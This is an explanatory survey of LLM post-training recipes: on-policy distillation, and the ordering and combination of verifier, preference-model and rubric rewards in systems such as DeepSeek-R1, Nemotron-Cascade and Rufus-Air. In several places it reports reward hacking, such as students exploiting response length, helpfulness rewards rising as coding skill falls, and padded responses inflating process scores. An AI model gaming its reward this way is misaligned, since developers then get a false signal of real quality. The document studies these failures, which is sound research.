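| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on a teacher's responses | 55.0% | 55.6% | – |
| followed by RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

In its own test, Thinking Machines first trained Qwen3-8B-Base with SFT on 400,000 prompts, and the model scored 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using about 77,000 prompts, then raised the score to 70%. By extrapolation, reaching 70% with SFT alone would have taken about 2 million prompts in total and 9 to 30 times as much compute as distillation. The multiple depends mainly on whether the compute for generating the SFT responses is included.

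These figures leave out training the teacher. Thinking Machines trained a model with RL for 70 steps, then distilled the result into the original model in fewer than ten steps. Distillation only had to copy the strategy that RL had found. *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) accordingly recommends using scarce checked problems for RL on models that can explore well, then using a teacher's token-level feedback to compress the result into a smaller model.

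Distillation can also repair forgetting. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on a mix of company documents and chat data. The model's score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its instruction-following score fell from 85% to 79%. Distillation on ordinary chat prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, then brought instruction following back up to 83% and raised the document score to 41%.

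On-policy distillation can fail even with a stronger teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that the student and teacher need compatible ways of reasoning, and that the teacher must have abilities the student hasn't already encountered in training. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* reports that students can exploit response length, and that limiting extreme token rewards reduces the problem. This conflicts with Thinking Machines' description of the reward as "unhackable", which it bases on the fact that a low KL means the teacher would probably have written the same text.

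### Distillation before RL

A student that has learned from a teacher can still go through RL afterwards. Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RL Starts before RL*, compared three ways of preparing an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with the same RL settings in each case. The table gives average scores on eight text benchmarks and, for a version that also reads images, on 20 others:

| Preparation | Text, before RL | Text, after RL | Images, before RL | Images, after RL |
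|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | 51.9 | 58.8 | 61.7 |
| SFT | 37.8 | 47.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| On-policy distillation | 37.0 | 59.2 | 60.7 | 63.0 |

In the text experiments, SFT gave the best score before RL and the worst after it. This seems to contradict the corrected baselines, where SFT was excellent preparation for RL. Part of the difference may be that Ding and colleagues began with pretrained models, whereas Qwen3-8B had already been through post-training, so SFT could overwrite useful behaviour.

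Distillation barely changed the text model's accuracy before RL. The distilled model's pass@64 on a sample of the RL problems was 80.0%, compared with 80.4% for the unprepared model, so coverage can't explain the later gap of 7.3 points. Dong and colleagues suggest, but have not tested directly, that the gap comes from the model's uncertainty at words that typically introduce a reasoning step. Entropy at those words was 1.05 after distillation but only 0.24 after SFT, so SFT left fewer alternatives for RL to reinforce.

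They also varied the direction of the KL divergence and the source of the text in the image experiments:

| Who wrote the text | Direction | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Reverse KL | 60.7 | 63.0 |
| Student | Forward KL | 60.2 | 64.9 |
| Teacher | Reverse KL | 57.1 | 61.9 |
| Teacher | Forward KL | 56.1 | 59.2 |

Training on the student's own text gave better results in every comparison. The best final model used the forward KL, which here is equivalent to a cross-entropy loss with the teacher's full set of token probabilities as the target. So cross-entropy prepared the model well for RL when the model trained on its own text and the target gave probability to more than one next token. The result comes from one pair of models, and the forward KL gave the best score on 14 of the 20 benchmarks.

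Running distillation and RL together brings back the problem of balancing two gradients. *SAF-OPD* (2026) reports that adding their advantages with a fixed weight makes entropy collapse, partly because the two are on different scales. In a GRPO group of eight responses, no RL advantage can exceed 2.65 in absolute value. But a token to which the student gives a probability of 50% and the teacher 0.001% has a distillation advantage of −10.8, enough to outweigh the verifier's score for the response.

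## How do reasoning models combine preference rewards with verifier rewards?

Distillation passes on a teacher's abilities, but someone must first train a teacher that both solves problems and answers people well. Neither verifier rewards nor preference rewards are enough on their own. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA point out that a program checking whether a summary stays within 300 words gives full reward to a badly written summary that meets the limit. A preference model can give that summary a low score, but it scores mathematics unreliably. When they left mathematics prompts in the preference stage, performance on AIME 2025 fell by 2%.

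Developers of reasoning models therefore use both rewards. They have to decide when each one applies and what to do if both score the same response.

### DeepSeek-R1 in four stages

DeepSeek first tried verifiers alone. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) took a pretrained model, skipped SFT, and ran GRPO with rewards for a correct answer and the required format. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024 during training. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and it was weak at writing and open-ended questions, none of which the reward measured.

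The recipe for DeepSeek-R1 itself has four stages:

1. **SFT.** R1-Zero wrote solutions to thousands of problems. The team kept the correct and readable ones, and annotators and another DeepSeek model rewrote them in a conversational style.
2. **RL with verifiers.** The rewards were those of R1-Zero plus a language reward, the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language.
3. **A second round of SFT.** The model from stage 2 wrote new solutions, of which the team kept about 600,000 correct ones. They added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and other general tasks.
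4. **RL with both rewards.** This stage lasted 1,700 steps. Verifiers scored the reasoning prompts, and reward models scored general prompts in the last 400 steps only.

The second round of SFT restarted from the pretrained model rather than the RL checkpoint, so it had no RL weights to overwrite. The gains from RL were passed to the next model through training examples.

In the last stage, one reward model scored helpfulness and another scored safety. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 preference pairs judged by DeepSeek-V3, so it learned a language model's preferences. It scored only the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, while the safety model scored the reasoning too. Guo and colleagues write the total reward as a sum, but either a verifier or a reward model scores each response, depending on the type of prompt.

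| Test | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | After stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| ArenaHard (preference) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preference) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

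The last stage raised the two preference scores by 17 and 25 points and AIME by less than 2. That stage used verifier rewards throughout, so the effect of the 400 steps with preference rewards can't be isolated from the table. In stage 2, RL with verifier rewards alone had lowered one preference score and raised the other. The first round of SFT lowered mathematics scores the most, which Guo and colleagues attribute to its small dataset. On CNMO, a Chinese mathematics competition, the finished model still scored below R1-Zero.

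Guo and colleagues limited the number of preference steps because more of them could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. The language reward hurt performance less. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, it kept the language consistent and left mathematics performance about the same, but slightly lowered the coding score.

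### Preference training first

Wang and colleagues put the preference stage at the start of RL. After SFT, they trained 8- and 14-billion-parameter models on one domain at a time: RLHF, then instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming and software engineering. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter model through the mathematics stage:

| Test | After SFT | After RLHF | After instruction RL | After mathematics RL |
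|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard (preference) | 71.7 | 89.9 | 86.3 | 84.0 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 66.3 | 45.5 | 83.3 | 84.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 72.3 | 80.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 56.7 | 67.3 | 65.9 | 68.1 |

RLHF raised the programming score by 10.6 points, although it used no mathematics or programming prompts. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to shorter reasoning. The reward model normally scored only the text after the reasoning, but if the reasoning never ended, it scored the unfinished response, usually giving it a low score. The model learned to repeat itself less, so more of its reasoning fitted within the token limit.

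The same stage lowered IFEval by 20.8 points. IFEval checks explicit constraints, such as a required length or keyword, and the reward model gave higher scores for qualities that could conflict with them. Instruction-following RL more than reversed this drop but lowered the preference score by 3.6 points and AIME 2025 by 2.8. Mathematics RL then had little effect on either kind of alignment test, and Wang and colleagues attributed most of the remaining differences to evaluation noise and checkpoint choice.

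Their RLHF ran for about 800 steps without a KL penalty, which is surprising given DeepSeek's experience with 400, though the steps differ in size. They used a large reward model, with 72 billion parameters, and drew the prompts from the reward model's training data. Prompts unfamiliar to the reward model often made training unstable or even made it collapse.

### The reverse order

Three months later, the same group changed the order in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They began RL with instruction following and moved RLHF to after a mixed stage of science questions, tool use and structured output. They had found that instruction training lowered preference scores, while their new version of RLHF had a negligible effect on instruction following. Running RLHF later could therefore restore preference scores with little loss in instruction following. On IFBench, a test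 of less familiar constraints, the model scored 83.1% after instruction RL and 82.9% after the full recipe.

In the first project, reversing these two stages had given much worse results. Several things changed between the projects. The new reward model had 235 billion parameters and reasoned about two responses before scoring them, which Wang and colleagues had suggested as a remedy for the conflict with instructions. RLHF also took only about 30 steps and used a KL penalty with β = 0.03. No published experiment tests these changes separately, and Yang and colleagues say that the best order depends on the model.

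They also used on-policy distillation to combine the signals without putting them into one reward. Between the mixed stage and RLHF, the model learned from three teachers, all earlier checkpoints from the same model family. The mathematics teacher was the SFT checkpoint, another had gone through RLHF, and the third had gone through the instruction and mixed stages. They could use the SFT checkpoint because it was already strong at mathematics, and RL with verifiers can shorten reasoning and harm that ability.

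From the same starting checkpoint, 52 steps of distillation raised the score on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2, a preference test, from 71.5 to 85.5, while 160 steps of RLHF raised it to 80.7. On creative writing, the two methods scored almost the same, at 71.0 and 71.2. The comparison does not count the training of the RLHF teacher.

### Ordering rewards by how easily a model can exploit them

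*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide from November, still gives the usual order as SFT, preference training and then RL with verifiers. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, an open recipe that Amazon published in September, put the preference reward last. They reason that a policy should spend as little time as possible training on a reward it can exploit. Their starting model has 106 billion parameters, and each stage continues from the previous checkpoint:

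| Stage | Source of reward | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Verifier | GPQA-Diamond | 68.2 | 73.5 |
| | | AIME 2025 | 90.8 | 88.0 |
| Coding | Verifier | LiveCodeBench v6 | 68.6 | 75.9 |
| Instruction following | Model judge with a rubric | IFBench | 63.8 | 77.8 |
| | | Multi-challenge (conversations) | 31.1 | 55.8 |
| General agent | Rule-based checks | Tau2-Retail (customer service) | 74.0 | 83.8 |
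| Coding agent | Tests | SWE-bench Verified | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| Search agent | Model judge | BrowseComp (web research) | 34.2 | 37.2 |
| RLHF | Reward model | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| | | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 |

Instruction following is trained early, even though a model judges the responses. Chang and colleagues saw no serious reward hacking. They argue that the policy's responses were already close to what the judge rewarded, so there was little to exploit.

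The final preference stage did little harm to the monitored abilities. Scores on IFBench and two years of AIME changed by at most 1.3 points. But this depended on the prompts. An unfiltered set of conversation prompts noticeably degraded coding and instruction following. With a second set, which had more varied tasks, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Prompts with complex constraints were unsuitable because the 8-billion-parameter reward model couldn't reliably detect whether a response met the constraints.

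Chang and colleagues acknowledge that putting the preference stage last doesn't protect the gains from earlier stages, since every stage changes the same weights. The SWE-bench Verified score fell from 67.8 after the coding-agent stage to 65.6 in the finished model. The table mostly measures each stage on the tests it was meant to improve, so it can't show much interference between stages. Chang and colleagues did not run the whole recipe in another order, so its good final scores are weak evidence for the ordering principle.

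The length of the preference stage may matter as much as its position. Nemotron-Cascade 2 and *Rufus-Air*, the two recipes with little reported harm from RLHF, both ran it for about 30 steps.

### When both scores apply to one response

DeepSeek-R1 avoided direct competition by choosing the reward according to the prompt. *TelecomGPT-R1* (2026), a recipe for telecommunications questions, does the same with four types of question. This leaves the style of a mathematical answer unscored, or the accuracy of a chatty one. To score both on the same response, the simplest method is a weighted sum:

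reward = α · v + (1 − α) · s

Here v is the verifier's score (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), s is the preference score, and α is the weight on correctness. A correct response outranks a wrong one only if α is greater than (1 − α) times the wrong response's preference score minus the correct one's, that is, α > (1 − α)(s_wrong − s_correct).

Take four responses to one mathematics problem, with preference scores between 0 and 1:

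| Response | Preference | Weighted sum, α = 0.2 | Each score normalised, then added | Gated reward | G3PO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 0.2 | 0.36 | −0.10 | 1.25 | +0.67 |
| B, correct | 0.6 | 0.68 | +1.37 | 1.59 | +2.00 |
| C, wrong | 0.9 | 0.72 | +0.46 | 0 | −0.67 |
| D, wrong | 0.3 | 0.24 | −1.73 | 0 | −2.00 |

With α = 0.2, the well-liked wrong answer C has the highest reward. The average reward is 0.50, so GRPO would make C more likely and the correct answer A less likely.

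If preference scores stay between 0 and 1, any α above 0.5 keeps a wrong answer from outscoring a correct one. But the scores of ordinary reward models have no fixed range. When Chang and colleagues scored a public set of human comparisons, the chosen responses averaged 17.06 and the rejected ones 12.08. If a wrong answer received the first score and a correct answer the second, the wrong one would win even at α = 0.8, by 3.41 to 3.22.

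Putting the two scores on a common scale doesn't solve the problem. The fourth column uses GDPO, a method that applies GRPO's normalisation to each score before adding them, and C still ranks above A. Normalising can even magnify trivial differences when all the responses in a group have similar preference scores.

In the instruction-following stage of their reasoning-only models, Wang and colleagues counted the preference score only for responses that satisfied every constraint. They normalised that score within the group, mapped it to the range from 0 to 1, and added it to a reward of 1. Responses that broke a constraint received 0. In early experiments, training this stage with the verifier alone had lowered preference scores.

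### Correctness first, preference second

Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, rank the whole group instead. Correct responses come first, and the preference score orders the responses within the correct and incorrect sets. The advantage depends only on the rank:

advantage = 2 − 4 · (rank − 1)/(G − 1)

G is the number of responses in the group. The best response always gets +2 and the worst −2. Tied responses share their average rank.

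Their preference score comes from a process reward model, which grades the steps of the reasoning. The experiments therefore test whether a learned score for reasoning can help a verifier, and say less about tone or politeness. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition problems and averaged accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Scores used | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Verifier | 37.4% |
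| GOPO, which uses ranks | Process score | 37.1% |
| GRPO, weighted sum, α = 0.2 | Both | 36.0% |
| GRPO, weighted sum, α = 0.5 | Both | 37.5% |
| GRPO, weighted sum, α = 0.8 | Both | 39.5% |
| GDPO | Both | 37.6% |
| G3PO | Both | 42.1% |

G3PO beat the best weighted sum on every benchmark, by 1.5 to 4.2 points. Pronesti and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from giving the verifier strict priority, but their analysis makes this doubtful for the last 2.6 points. If process scores lie between 0 and 1, a weighted sum with α = 0.8 already ranks responses in the same order as G3PO, with every correct response above every wrong one. The two methods then differ only in how they turn that order into advantages. G3PO spaces advantages evenly by rank, which gives the process score more influence among correct responses and limits the advantage of a single correct response in a large group.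 Either effect could explain the gain, and the mathematics results come from a single run of each method.

The gains were smaller elsewhere. On four sets of medical questions, G3PO averaged 65.2% and GRPO 62.7%. On judging the risk of bias in clinical trials, G3PO scored 59.5%, GRPO 57.7% and GOPO 54.7%.

Strict ranking has its own drawbacks. If all eight responses to a problem are wrong, the most preferred one still gets an advantage of +2, whereas the gated reward would give no signal. If seven of the eight are correct, the least preferred correct response gets −1.43, so training discourages it. Because the verifier's result always overrides preference, a correct response that the verifier rejects for its format ranks below every response it accepts, however good its reasoning.

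The policy can still exploit the process score. Pronesti and colleagues trained on for three times the usual number of steps:

| Method | Steps | Accuracy | Process score | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the summed scores | Usual | 76.4% | 0.65 | 410 |
| | Three times as many | 74.8% | 0.91 | 981 |
| G3PO | Usual | 78.1% | 0.64 | 395 |
| | Three times as many | 77.6% | 0.77 | 740 |

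Under both methods, responses grew much longer and earned higher process scores, but accuracy fell by half a point with G3PO and by 1.6 points with GRPO.

### Rubrics for tasks without a checker

Many questions have no single answer to check but do have identifiable requirements. A rubric lists these requirements, and a language model judges whether a response meets each one. Rubrics are more specific than an overall preference and more flexible than a program. In the RaR-Medicine dataset, for example, each question has its own criteria, weighted by importance. A response's score is the combined weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the combined weight of all the criteria.

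Adding up rubric criteria brings back the problem of the weighted sum, because points for minor criteria can outweigh points for the most important one. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for the right diagnosis, 3 for suggesting a follow-up test, 3 for listing warning signs and 2 for advice on when to return. A short answer with only the right diagnosis scores 5 out of 13, while a thorough answer with the wrong diagnosis can score 8. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) addresses reward hacking in rubric-based training, where the standard method scores each criterion separately and sums the results.

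The wording of the criteria can cause errors too. RaR-Medicine gives its pitfall criteria negative weights, but most of them describe avoiding a mistake, as in "Does not mention X". A judge that applied them literally would deduct points from answers that avoided the mistake. Pronesti and colleagues noticed this when they used the rubrics for evaluation, so they made these weights positive. With Claude Opus 5 as the judge, their medical model scored 48.1% and GRPO scored 45.4%. GOPO, which was trained without a correctness reward, scored 19.1%.

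Rubrics can also give partial credit on tasks with a checkable answer. *V-Rubrics* (2026) added rubric credit to the answer reward of an 8-billion-parameter model that reads images. The model averaged 1.79 points higher on general and knowledge tests than with the answer reward alone. The gains were larger on visual mathematics, charts and logic, although the answer reward alone remained better on some of those tests. *TelecomGPT-R1* uses a rubric to catch cases where the model finds the right candidate in its reasoning but then rejects it.

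### Safety is mostly unmeasured

The papers on these recipes measure the conflict between preference and instruction following in some detail, but they don't measure how verifier training affects safety. The stage-by-stage results for DeepSeek-R1, Nemotron-Cascade and *Rufus-Air* include no safety test. Guo and colleagues rate the finished DeepSeek-R1 as moderately safe, comparable to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and safer when a separate risk-control system filters its use. A rating of the finished model can't show whether RL with verifiers had weakened safety or whether the final stage had restored it.

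In *Rufus-Air*, Chang and colleagues relied on RLHF to make responses harmless because no earlier stage explicitly checked final responses for harmful or incoherent content. They evaluated the RLHF stage with Arena-Hard, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers on difficult or creative requests.
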